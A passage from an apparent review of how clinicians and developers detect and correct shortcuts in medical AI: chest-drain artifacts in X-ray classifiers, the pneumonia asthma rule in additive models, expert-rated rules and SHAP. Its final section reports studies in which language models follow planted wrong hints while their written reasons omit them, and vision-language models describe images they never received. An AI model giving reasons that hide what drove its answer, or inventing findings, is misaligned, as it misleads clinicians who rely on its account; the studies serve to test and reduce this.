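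The training X-rays had no drain labels, so the agent proposed training a separate drain detector on a small public dataset, and the clinician approved. The agent used the detector's predictions to balance the training images across the four combinations of drain and collapse. It also used adversarial training to reduce the information about drains in the network, and two general methods to discourage over-confident predictions. The agent could make up to 30 rounds of changes, each limited to 30 minutes of training, and kept a change only if it improved a fixed validation score. It had no access to the test images while making these changes.

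| Measure | Without the drain correction | With the drain correction |
|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation between drain and pneumothorax | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Share of false alarms that occurred on images with a drain | 40% | 19% |
| Drain-free AUROC, SIIM-ACR collection | 0.817 | 0.861 |
| Drain-free AUROC, VinDr-CXR collection | 0.873 | 0.963 |
| Drain-free AUROC, Nagoya hospital | 0.701 | 0.898 |

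The partial correlation presumably measures how closely the model's output follows the drain among patients with the same true diagnosis, so a value near zero is good. If drains had no effect, about 16% of false alarms would have been on images with a drain, and the corrected model came close to that. An increase in other false alarms is unlikely to explain the whole drop in this share, because the model also gave lower probabilities to X-rays that showed a drain but no collapse. Such an increase could lower the share even if the number of false alarms on images with a drain stayed the same. For example, 40 such false alarms would be 40% of 100 but 19% of 210.

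The AUROC for patients without a drain is the most useful figure for an emergency department. It improved in every group of patients tested, with a large increase at Nagoya. This is better evidence than any heatmap in the study that the model had become more useful for these patients.

However, the drain labels in these tests came from the same detector that supplied the labels for retraining. It found every drain in its own test set and was 97.1% accurate there, but those X-rays came from the same collection as the training images. Nobody manually checked its labels at the other hospitals. If it missed a certain type of drain at Nagoya, some patients labeled "drain-free" there had drains. A radiologist could test this by checking a few hundred images.

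The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing the shortcut. The agent's general training methods can by themselves improve performance at new hospitals. To separate the effects, developers would have to train another model with the same methods but without the drain labels.

The corrected model detected only 55% of collapsed lungs in patients who already had a drain, compared with 68% in patients without one. Overall sensitivity was about 60%, so roughly six in ten of the collapsed lungs must have been in patients with a drain, where the model performed worse. According to the agent's user guide, nobody has validated the model for these patients.

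The lower figure could mean that the correction went too far and the model now treats a drain as evidence against a collapsed lung. These cases could also be harder, since a drain may have partly re-expanded the lung and left less trapped air to see. Editing the drain out of a sample of these images would help distinguish the two explanations. If the model's estimated probability of a collapse then rises, it has been treating the drain as evidence against one.

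### What the case shows about explanations

Zhao and colleagues' work shows that a clinician's knowledge can be enough to start a useful correction, and that developers can make it without explanation-based training. The team computed heatmaps only after developing the model. On one collection, the highest point of the corrected model's heatmap fell inside the marked area 17.8 times as often as expected by chance. The model also located collapses better than several large medical models, but those models differ from it in many other ways, so the comparison does not show how much the drain correction improved the heatmaps.

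The case is weak evidence against using explanations to find shortcuts, because the chest drain is probably the best-known shortcut in chest X-rays. A clinician would be much less likely to name the inverted colours at Mount Sinai or the size of the "L" marker in hand X-rays. Zhao and colleagues themselves warn that even experienced clinicians can struggle to detect shortcuts that come from image acquisition or annotation.

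*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) instead starts from the internal features of a pneumothorax classifier. For each feature, an AI agent receives the five training X-rays on which it is most active, with the active areas highlighted. The agent scores the feature from 0 (clear evidence of pneumothorax) to 10 (clearly a device, border or other irrelevant cue). This could identify features that nobody had thought to name, but the agent's judgment would need the same checks as a clinician's.

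A fair test of the two approaches would give one team only the clinicians' list of suspected features and another team the same list plus explanations. The researchers would then count how many additional shortcuts the second team found and confirmed by experiment.

### Signs that a correction has failed

A model that can no longer use the drain may switch to another shortcut that accompanies treatment, such as the look of images from a portable machine. The usual sign is a good result on the artifact-inserted test set with little or no improvement in the worst subgroup or at outside hospitals. Developers should repeat the original search on the corrected model. In the 2023 skin study, the separate group of band-aid images on the SpRAy map disappeared after that correction, and the researchers found no new shortcuts. They warned that new ones might emerge if developers retrained more of the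 network.

Inserting a known artifact can't reveal whether the corrected model has switched to a feature that nobody can see, such as the diffuse signs of a patient's sex or race. To check for such features, a team has to compare the model's results across recorded groups of patients. It should also test suspected features together, because removing one may increase the model's reliance on another. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* includes tests with two artificial artifacts at once, each linked to a different diagnosis.

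A correction can damage valid features, and the clearest sign is a fall in accuracy on images that never contained the artifact. P-ClArC, which removes the artifact's direction from the network's activations, cut VGG16's accuracy on ordinary skin images from 0.85 to 0.42. Those images did not contain the artifact, a planted circle, so the network must have lost evidence it needed for the diagnosis. The version that removes the direction only under certain conditions kept accuracy on ordinary images at 0.84 and was just as accurate as P-ClArC on images with the circle inserted (0.59, compared with 0.58).

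A smaller fall in accuracy is harder to judge if the ordinary test images contain the shortcut, because some fall is expected when the model stops using it. Developers can list the cases that the original model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. If most are collapsed lungs with a drain, the model may just have stopped using the shortcut. If many are collapsed lungs without a drain, it has probably lost valid evidence, and a radiologist should check which signs it now misses.

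If accuracy with the artifact inserted stays very low whichever correction developers try, this suggests that the artifact is too strong for last-layer retraining. Pahde and colleagues retrained the last layers of VGG-16 on skin images with planted text. F1 with the text inserted was 7.7 without correction, 7.2 after CDEP, 7.6 after P-ClArC and 12.5 after A-ClArC. The gradient penalty raised it to 39.2, half the ordinary score. They concluded that the network could not learn another way to make these predictions by changing only its last layers.

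Researchers disagree about how common this problem is. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), which introduced Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), argues that networks usually learn the relevant features well enough for last-layer retraining to work. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested DFR on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it could improve accuracy in the worst group but left the model susceptible to irrelevant features.

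The planted-text results suggest how both could be right. Nine in ten melanoma training images had no text, and the network did well on ordinary images, so it must have learned to use the lesion. But by the last layers, the text's signal was probably so strong that reweighting could not recover the evidence from the lesion. When this happens, developers have to retrain earlier layers on images in which the artifact appears equally often in each class, then repeat all the checks, including the search for new shortcuts.

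## Correcting risk models built on patient records

A model built on patient records takes named inputs, such as age, heart rate and history of asthma. If the model is simple enough, a clinician can see how each input affects the predicted risk and change that effect without retraining the model. Developers have to retrain an image network and then check what changed, because it has no single setting for a feature such as a chest drain.

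The shortcuts in patient records also differ from those in images. Records rarely contain a stray mark like a ruler, but much of the data reflects what doctors decided and how staff entered it. A misleading feature is often a real medical fact that is linked to the outcome because of how patients were treated.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large US project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One method produced readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a later talk, the developers asked the project's doctors about this rule. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the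 pattern in the data was probably real.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) explains why patient records can make asthma appear to lower the risk of dying from pneumonia. Pneumonia patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Their risk is much higher without hospital care, and a doctor needs to know that risk before sending someone home.

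The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler model with one weight per variable. The networks had almost certainly learned the asthma pattern too. Caruana and colleagues list three ways to repair a network, and a fourth that works for logistic regression. Some of the drawbacks in the table are inferences rather than findings from their paper.

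| Correction | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Retrain without the asthma patients | The model has no evidence about the patients left out |
| Remove the asthma column and retrain | Other columns can still reveal who has asthma |
| Relabel all asthma patients as deaths | The label now confuses intensive care with death |
| Set the asthma weight to zero or a positive number | Someone has to choose the number |

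The asthma error could be fixed, but the team still rejected the neural networks and used logistic regression because nobody could tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might recommend sending them home.

This caution now looks justified. Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on one of the project's datasets and found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. They suspect the cause is again earlier and more intensive care. The original project's researchers had not noticed either pattern.

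### Reading and editing an additive model

The readable model was a generalised additive model. It gives each variable its own curve and adds up the values:

risk score = baseline + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(breathing rate) + *f*₃(asthma) + …

A curve can have any shape, and for a yes-or-no variable it is two values. The model can also include terms for pairs of variables. For example, the pneumonia model had a term for age and cancer together, because cancer raised the risk most in the youngest patients. The software fits the curves for single variables first, then ranks all pairs by how well they explain the remaining errors and keeps the best ones.

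The pneumonia model had 46 terms for single features and 10 for pairs of features, and was trained on data from 9,847 patients. Its AUROC on another 4,352 patients was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. These differences are small, but using a readable model did not reduce accuracy on these data.

The total is in log odds, which convert to a probability by

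probability = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−score)).

The table uses invented scores for one patient to show the effect of removing the asthma term, and of redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk.

| Term | Original | Asthma removed | Asthma redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.2 | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| Age 82 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| 36 breaths a minute | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| High blood urea | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
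| Asthma | −0.9 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Total | −1.6 | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Risk of death | 17% | 33% | 43% |

In the original model, the risk is 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^1.6) = 0.17. Removing the asthma term raises it to 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^0.7) = 0.33. If the hospital admits patients with a risk above 0.25, it would now admit this patient.

Removing a variable's curve leaves the rest of the model unchanged, because the model adds its terms together. The software also shifts every curve to average zero across the training patients, so removing one doesn't change the average score. An editor still has to look for pair terms that include the same variable, since they could keep part of its effect.

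Reading the curves can also expose faults in the data. In the pneumonia records, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, and none had a rate between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered normal or unmeasured rates as zero.

This kind of review becomes impractical when a model has many curves. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, for hospital readmission, with more than 4,000 terms. They suggest sorting terms by importance, or by how much each contributes to one patient's risk. Sorting makes the review manageable, but a harmful term that matters only to a small group of patients may never rank near the top.

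### GAM Changer

Editing an additive model originally required writing code. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool developed with physicians that shows each curve on screen and lets the user change it with a mouse. The user selects a stretch of the curve and can flatten it, drag it up or down, draw a straight line across it, force it to rise or fall steadily, or delete its effect.

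The tool has several safeguards. After every edit, it recalculates accuracy for all patients, for those in the selected stretch, or for a subgroup such as women. It lists the other characteristics that are unusually common among the affected patients. It records every edit with a note of the reason, lets the user undo any edit, and requires the user to confirm all edits before saving the model.

Two physicians on the research team tried it. One had trained a model on 26,564 children to predict who should receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The predicted risk dipped for children with temperatures between 103 and 104°F. The dip had no physiological basis, and the team suspected that doctors delay treatment at these temperatures while they see whether fever medicine works. The physician flattened the dip so that the model would not underestimate these children's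 risk.

Choosing an editing tool also takes clinical knowledge, as a second edit shows. The model's predicted risk fluctuated as breathing rate rose above normal. A straight line would have smoothed this out, but it would also have removed a plateau at moderately fast rates, which are common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis who don't need sepsis treatment. The physician instead chose the tool that makes the smallest changes needed to keep the curve from falling.

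The team also edited the pneumonia model. They removed the asthma term's effect and raised the risk for patients over 100, to whom the original model had assigned the risk of people about 30 years younger. The age edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the tool and turned two correct predictions into false alarms, so overall accuracy fell by 0.0004. The tool showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women.

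These figures can reveal unexpected damage from an edit, but they can't show that the edit is right. They come from the same records as the original pattern, so removing a treatment effect will usually look like a small loss. The physicians judged the edits by their own knowledge, and nobody tested the edited models on patients who had received different care.

People may also disagree about what to edit. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try the tool on a loan model. Five thought one odd-looking pattern made sense, yet two of those five changed it anyway, for different reasons. Another participant preferred retraining the model to editing it by hand because retraining seemed more objective. The developers acknowledge that their safeguards can't prevent a careless or malicious edit, so independent reviewers are as necessary here as in the protocol described earlier.

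### Comparing clinicians' rankings with the data

A clinician who reads a curve already knows what the model learned and may find a reason to accept it. Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, avoided this by asking clinicians to estimate risks without seeing the data's answer. They used records of 24,508 intensive care patients and 17 variables to predict death in hospital. The method has four steps:

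1. Software trains a set of decision trees and turns each path through a tree into a rule, such as "over 75, with low blood pressure and reduced consciousness". A regression then discards most of the rules. In this study, 126 remained.
2. Clinicians see the typical values for the patients each rule covers, beside those for all patients. They rate the group's risk on a five-point scale from "highly decrease" to "highly increase".
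3. Software ranks the rules twice, by the clinicians' average rating and by the actual death rate.
4. Developers investigate the rules with the largest gaps between the two ranks.

Fifteen clinicians rated all 126 rules, taking 41 minutes on average. Their ratings generally rose with the death rate, but some of the largest gaps between the two revealed faults in the data.

One such rule covered patients with very low scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness. Clinicians ranked these patients' risk far higher than it ranked in the data. In the database, intubated patients (those with a breathing tube) had the lowest possible score because staff couldn't assess their responses. The low scores therefore included both people in a deep coma and people who simply couldn't answer. Among patients with a score below 8, 28% of those who were not intubated died, compared with 19%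 of intubated patients.

Other rules involved the ratio of oxygen in the blood to oxygen in the air the patient breathes. Clinicians rated a high ratio as a good sign, which it normally is, but the data showed a higher risk. The measurement was missing for 54% of patients, and the researchers had filled each gap with the average, 332.6. The disputed rules covered only patients with ratios above that value, so all of them had a real measurement. About 60% of patients with a measurement were intubated. Among patients with a ratio above 336.67, 13% of those intubated died, compared with 4.6% of the others. The model was using the ratio to detect intubation, which was not among its variables.

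Sometimes a large gap means that the clinicians are wrong, not the data. The clinicians overestimated the risk for patients over 80 who were otherwise stable, and underestimated the danger of high blood urea and bilirubin, both of which are known to affect mortality. Each gap needs to be investigated before anyone changes the model.

Gennatas and colleagues also used the gaps to correct the model automatically. In one version, developers delete the most disputed rules. In another, they retrain with the loss

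loss = prediction error + λ × Σ (gap ÷ spread) × |weight|,

where the gap is the difference in rank, ignoring its sign, and the spread is the standard deviation of the clinicians' ratings. If a rule has a gap of 40 and a spread of 0.5, its weight carries a penalty of 80λ. If the clinicians disagree more among themselves and the spread is 1, the penalty is only 40λ.

Deleting disputed rules lowered the AUROC on held-out patients from the original database. It raised the AUROC on new patients from the following four years and on a later version of the same records, in which the database's owners had recoded some variables. Without the disputed rules, the model needed about 400 training patients, instead of about 800, to reach its best performance on the later records. However, deleting all but the 53 least disputed rules made the model worse.

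All the patients came from one hospital, so these results show resistance to changes in coding and changes over time but don't test a change of hospital. Gennatas and colleagues also warn that validation cases drawn from the original data would favour a λ of zero, for the same reason that biased validation images favour no penalty in an image model.

### Later tests

In *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025) tested the method at a second hospital. Their model predicts whether a child in intensive care will come off a ventilator successfully 12 hours later. Twenty-five doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists rated 46 rules, taking a median of about 20 minutes.

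Deleting the three most disputed rules raised the AUROC at the second hospital from 0.791 to 0.799 but lowered it slightly at the first, from 0.817 to 0.814. The gain was statistically significant, but the researchers consider it unlikely to matter clinically. They tried several versions and had no separate data for choosing among them, so the best result may slightly overstate the improvement. Both hospitals belong to the same academic health system, so there may have been less to correct using the clinicians' knowledge.

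The most disputed rule covered children who had been on a ventilator for only 12 hours. None of them came off successfully in the training data, yet the clinicians ranked their chances among the highest. In the two test sets, 20% and 40% succeeded, so the training data understated their chances. But the clinicians may have been wrong too. The researchers suspect some took "12 hours" to mean that a doctor already considered the child ready to come off, when it meant only that the child was still on the ventilator at that point.

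*Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger example, an intensive care warning system built from bedside monitor readings. Software extracted 3,198 rules and cut them to 389. After clinicians reviewed these and the developers retrained the model, 180 rules remained, and F1 on the internal test set rose from 0.52 to 0.56. The reported figures don't separate the effect of the review from that of the retraining.

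On an American database, the final system had an F1 of 0.53, compared with 0.48 for the best version of the original random forest. It caught fewer of the 2,529 emergencies (1,045, compared with 1,109), so its higher F1 came from fewer false alarms. Its median warning time was also shorter, at 20 minutes instead of 40. The research team's affiliations include Mindray, which makes the monitors.

### SHAP scores and correlated variables

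Neural networks and large sets of decision trees have no curves to edit, so developers often explain them with scores computed after training. Mandreoli, Ferrari and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world data mining meets clinical practice*, describe using SHAP this way on records of patients with HIV and COVID-19. The scores ranked the variables overall and for individual patients, and highlighted anomalies. Mandreoli and colleagues add that physicians can usually give feedback on a model only at a technical level that doesn't suit them, and that repeated rounds of explanation and correction were not yet routine in healthcare.

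SHAP divides the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction among the variables. Suppose the average predicted risk is 11%, this patient's is 6%, and the model uses only asthma and an inhaler prescription. The software estimates that the predicted risk would be 7% given only the asthma and 8% given only the inhaler prescription.

| Order | Effect of asthma | Effect of inhaler |
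|---|---|---|
| Asthma first | 11% to 7%, or −4 points | 7% to 6%, or −1 point |
| Inhaler first | 8% to 6%, or −2 points | 11% to 8%, or −3 points |
| Average (SHAP score) | −3 points | −2 points |

The scores add up to −5 points, the whole difference. With more variables, the software averages over many more orders.

Estimating a prediction from only some of the variables is difficult because the software has to fill in the rest. It can take the missing values from random patients, which creates unlikely combinations such as an inhaler without asthma. Or it can take them from similar patients, which can give credit to a variable the model ignores. Suppose the model uses only asthma, and exactly the same patients have asthma and inhalers. The first method gives asthma all 5 points. The second gives 2.5 points to each variable, because each can be inferred from the other.

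Correlation between variables can also hide a shortcut from a reviewer. If a model spreads those 5 points evenly over ten related variables, such as prescriptions and clinic visits, each scores only half a point and none stands out. Developers can reduce this problem by adding up the scores of related variables and showing clinicians the total for each group.

A SHAP score describes the model but isn't part of it, so a clinician who rejects a variable can't correct the model by changing the variable's SHAP score. Removing the variable and retraining can still leave most of the shortcut in place. Suppose that, in a linear model with standardised variables, asthma and inhaler use have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, and correlations of −0.30 and −0.28 respectively with death. Least squares then gives the weights in the first row below. The last column shows how much the predicted risk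 falls as asthma rises by one standard deviation, including the part that comes through inhaler use.

| Model | Asthma weight | Inhaler weight | Total change with asthma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.25 | −0.05 | −0.30 |
| Asthma weight set to zero, no retraining | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Asthma column removed, model retrained | None | −0.28 | −0.25 |

Setting the column's weight to zero removes about five sixths of the effect, but removing the column and retraining removes only about one sixth, because the retrained model gives more weight to the inhaler column. Caruana and colleagues similarly warn that retraining an additive model after removing a variable changes the curves of the variables correlated with it.

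Real patient records can contain very strong proxies for a variable. Gennatas and colleagues found that the other variables in their intensive care data could predict intubation with 97% accuracy, so leaving out an intubation column would have removed almost no information. After any correction, developers should therefore compare the predicted risks of otherwise similarly ill patients with and without asthma, even if the model no longer has an asthma column.

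### Patterns that depend on current care

The asthma term is wrong for deciding whom to send home but can be useful for other purposes. In a later talk, Caruana (2022) described the unedited pneumonia model as a good one for health insurers and said it needed repair before it could guide treatment. An insurer wants to forecast patients' outcomes under the care they receive. As long as hospitals keep treating asthma patients intensively, fewer of them will die, so removing the term would make the forecast worse.

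For each suspicious term, clinicians can ask whether acting on the prediction would change the care that produced the pattern. A forecast of total deaths next winter does not change how asthma patients are treated, so the asthma term can stay. If the model helps to decide who gets a hospital bed, however, asthma patients could lose the treatment that made asthma look protective. A hospital that needs the model for both purposes should keep two versions and state clearly what each is for.

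The edited model will probably overestimate deaths among asthma patients who still receive intensive care. This is acceptable if the score is meant to show how much a patient needs care, but users have to know that the score is no longer a forecast of death.

Choosing the new value is harder than removing the old one. Zero is probably too low, since doctors expect untreated asthma to raise the risk, and Wang, Kale and colleagues call their edit conservative for this reason. The right value can't be estimated from the records because they include few asthma patients who went without intensive treatment, and withholding it to find out would be unethical. In the invented example above, using +0.4 instead of zero raises the patient's predicted risk from 33% to 43%. The choice between them would rest on clinical judgment or outside evidence.

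In some models, the outcome itself reflects treatment decisions. The ventilator model of Digitale and colleagues used the label "not successful" for every child whom doctors had not yet tried to take off the ventilator. The researchers acknowledge that it therefore mainly predicts when doctors choose to try, rather than whether an earlier attempt would have worked. Editing its rules can't fix this, because the model must be trained on a different outcome.

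## Clinical language models and feedback on their written reasons

A language model generates a written reason word by word, the same way it generates the answer. By contrast, software computes a heatmap from a network's activations or gradients, and the asthma term in an additive model is part of the model's calculation. A language model's training has also favoured text that resembles what a doctor would write. Its reason can therefore be medically sound even when something else in the case determined the answer.

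If a model gives its answer before its reason, the reason cannot have influenced the answer. Many models now generate their reasoning first, which is known as chain of thought. This reasoning becomes part of the input for the answer and can affect it. But the original case is still in the input too, so the answer can depend on a detail that is missing from the reasoning. Readers can easily miss this, since the clinicians in Kayser and colleagues' study were more likely to accept a wrong suggestion when its written reason was largely correct.

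### Testing a written reason

Researchers test written reasons much as they test image models, by editing the input:

- They change a detail that should not matter, such as the order of the answer options. If the answer changes, they check whether the reason mentions that detail.
- They plant a hint that points to a particular answer and check both whether the model follows it and whether the reason mentions it.
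- They remove the evidence that the reason cites. If the answer stays the same, the evidence may not have been necessary.

*Lie to Me* (2026) describes a further test in which researchers cut the model's reasoning short, insert a mistake into it or reword it, then check whether the final answer changes.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues ran the three input tests on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, using 100 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The order of the options had little effect. After three worked examples in which the correct option was always B, the models chose B on only 1% to 2% of the questions with a different correct answer.

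Hints had a large effect. The researchers added a sentence to each question that named a wrong option as the correct answer.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that matched the wrong hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Fall in accuracy (points) | 65 | 69 | 74 |
| Explanations that mentioned the hint | Almost none | 51% | Almost none |

A sentence that states the answer is an unusually strong cue, and developers train these models to take account of what users tell them. The closest clinical equivalent is probably a referral letter that names a suspected diagnosis. It is more worrying that the explanations usually didn't mention the hint, because a doctor who read only those explanations would not have known that the hint had overridden the medical evidence.

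Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can leave out a hint and still be faithful, because any short text omits most of what influenced the answer. In their non-medical tests, many of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures, more than half of them for some models. When they allowed more computation per question, explanations mentioned the hint up to 90% of the time in some settings. But length limits don't easily explain the differences between the three medical models, because Claude's explanations mentioned the hint most often, and Claude was the only model whose output length Afolabi and colleagues had to limit. Even when an explanation that omits the hint is faithful, the reader doesn't learn about the hint from it.

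For the removal test, each reasoning step had to include an exact quotation from the question. Afolabi and colleagues blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of removals changed the answer. The researchers concluded that removals helped more often than they harmed, but they were comparing percentages of groups of very different sizes. The models had answered 86 to 92 questions correctly and only 8 to 14 incorrectly, so correcting a few wrong answers was enough to produce a high percentage. Overall accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points, so removals did more harm than good.

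In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test on six models with 150 MedQA questions. Removing a cited concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time. Answers changed less often when they were originally correct (21.2%) than when they were wrong (39.8%). They interpret this as a sign that models reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

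Two other explanations are possible. An exam case usually contains several clues to the same diagnosis, so a model may have used the removed clue and still be able to reach the same answer from the others, as can happen when developers remove one artifact from an image. Unstable answers could also produce this pattern, because a model that gives different answers to the same question will often appear to respond to an edit. Bolla and colleagues asked each question ten times and found that removals changed the answer more often where the repeated answers varied more (a correlation of −0.47 between consistency and the share of removals that changed the answer).

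Overlapping clues make reasons seem less faithful than they are, while random variation makes them seem more faithful, so neither 10% nor 23% is a reliable estimate of the share of cited reasons that affect the answer. A better test would remove all the cited evidence at once and also repeat the unedited question to measure how often the answer changes by chance.

Removing cited evidence also cannot reveal a shortcut that the written reason doesn't mention. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) addresses this by changing clinical concepts in the question, whether or not the explanation cites them. It compares each concept's effect on the answer with the effect that the explanations imply, using 50 responses per question. In one case, the patient's mental status on arrival had the largest effect of any concept on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, but the explanations never mentioned it. Mental status may be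 good evidence, so this example shows an incomplete explanation rather than a shortcut. The same method could test a suspected shortcut, such as the hospital's name.

A second model's agreement on an answer isn't much reassurance. Bolla and colleagues found that pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. Some of this gap may be due to models using different names for the same finding.

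### Descriptions of images that were not there

Models that take both images and text can convincingly describe an image they were never given. For *Mirage*, a Stanford University preprint, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories and sent them to models with no images attached. One question was what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray". The study covered 12 models, according to Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate*.

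On average, the models described visual details more than 60% of the time without expressing doubt or mentioning that the image was missing. The researchers call such a description a mirage. When they added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models. GPT-5 judged which responses counted as mirages.

When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle, each with microscopic details that fit its answer. The researchers also asked Gemini-3-Pro for a diagnosis from five types of medical image, 200 times for each type, in a prompt that falsely stated that an image was attached. The model often reported normal results, but it reported diseases more often overall, including heart attacks that would need immediate treatment.

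Like the text-only version of MedGemma described earlier, these models can score well on image questions without the images. Across six collections of questions, four models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. A small text-only model trained on 100,000 chest X-ray questions with the images removed beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

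When the prompt stated that the image was missing and asked for a guess, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell on all three collections tested. Developers often use such a prompt to find questions that a model can answer from the text alone, but this result suggests that the prompt will miss some of them and that leaving out the image without comment is a better test.

A model may use an X-ray when it has one and invent findings when it doesn't, and Asadi and colleagues don't claim that models ignore the images they receive. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that nobody can identify a mirage from the output alone when an image is present, so it compares each answer with the one the model gives without the image.

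A clinician who reviews only a model's written reasons cannot tell whether the model used the scan. For example, a radiologist might review a reason that describes a thin white line at the edge of the right lung with no lung markings beyond it. This is a good description of a collapsed lung, even if the model never received an X-ray. If the radiologist approves it and developers use that approval in training, they may reward an invented finding.

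A reviewer who opened the X-ray beside the model's text would see which findings are absent from the image, but a correct finding could still be a lucky guess. Developers should therefore run each question again with no image and with another patient's image, and give the reviewer the results. In ordinary use, software should confirm that the model has received the image before it answers.

Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used this kind of swap on 400 medical image questions. They tested three versions of one model, and 68% to 74% of the responses described something in the image. In 38% to 43% of all responses, the model described a visual finding but gave the same answer when it received a different image. This doesn't prove that the model ignored the image every time, because the answer to a question such as "Is the liver normal?" may be yes for both patients.

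Training can reduce mirages. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trained ten base models with blank and mismatched images, for which the correct response was to decline. The models gave unsupported descriptions in 45% to 88% of these cases before training and 3% to 18% afterwards. The remaining failures involved images of the right type from the wrong case, so a model could still miss a mix-up between two patients' chest X-rays. After training, the models also began to refuse some valid images.

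### Four ways to train on a physician's correction

Consider an invented case. A 62-year-old woman has become breathless two weeks after hip surgery, and her left calf is swollen. Her notes also record that a doctor has ordered a CT scan to look for clots in the lungs. A language model gives this reasoning:

1. Recent surgery and a swollen calf make a clot more likely.
2. A doctor has ordered a CT scan for clots, which supports the diagnosis.
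3. The most likely diagnosis is a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lungs).

The physician agrees with the diagnosis but marks step 2 as irrelevant. The scan order, like ink around a mole, shows what another doctor suspected. A model that relies on it will be least useful when nobody has suspected a clot yet. Developers can use this feedback in four ways.

**Corrected reasons.** The physician deletes step 2, and the edited text becomes a training example. Training then raises the probability of each word in it, given the notes and the words before it:

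loss = −Σ log(probability of the next word).

The model learns to write reasons that cite the surgery and the calf. But the scan order is still in the notes, and the loss does not penalize the model for using it to choose the words "pulmonary embolism".

**Ranked pairs.** The physician compares the original response (A) with one that omits step 2 (B) and prefers B. Developers usually train a separate reward model on many such choices. It gives each response a score *r*, so that

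probability that B is preferred = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(*r*_B − *r*_A)).

If B scores 2 and A scores 1, the probability that B is preferred is 73%. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with higher scores, or train it on the pairs directly. The ranking doesn't show why B is better, and since B is also shorter, the model may partly learn to write shorter responses.

**Graded steps.** The physician marks the three steps plus, minus and plus. A grading model learns to predict these marks and can then score each step of new reasoning. This identifies the exact step at fault, but only if relevance is one of the grading criteria. In *MedPRMBench* (2026), a test for such graders, the prompt tells the grader to judge whether a step is medically correct and logically sound. A grader might accept step 2 because the doctor did order the scan. *FaithMed* (2026) uses different criteria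 for different kinds of step, such as searching for evidence or applying it to the patient, and compares each step with alternatives from a similar point in the reasoning.

A physician writes a scoring rubric, which is a list of criteria with points, and a language model checks each response against it. In the table, we assume that both versions of the response also advise urgent assessment.

| Criterion | Points | Original | Without step 2 |
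|---|---|---|---|
| Names pulmonary embolism | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Cites the surgery and the swollen calf | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Advises urgent assessment | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Uses the scan order as evidence | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| Total | | 6 | 10 |

The reward is the total divided by the available positive points, so the original earns 0.6 and the edited version 1.0. A rubric can be reused to grade any new response to the same case, and the criterion about scan orders could apply to other cases too. Writing a rubric for every case takes physicians a lot of time. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) instead used language models to write 7 to 20 criteria per question from reference answers.

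All four methods favour text without step 2, and none checks whether the scan order affected the diagnosis. A model that relies on the order without mentioning it would get the full 10 points. Developers also need edited notes, like the altered X-rays described earlier, to change what determines the answer. They could remove the scan order from the notes of patients who had a clot and add it to the notes of patients whose breathlessness had another cause, while keeping the correct diagnoses.

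### Measured gains

Most recent medical systems of this kind use rubrics. The usual test is OpenAI's HealthBench, which has about 48,000 physician-written criteria. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that HealthBench's automatic grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compared several ways of training the same small language model, Qwen3-4B. The table gives scores out of 100 on HealthBench and MedQA exam questions.

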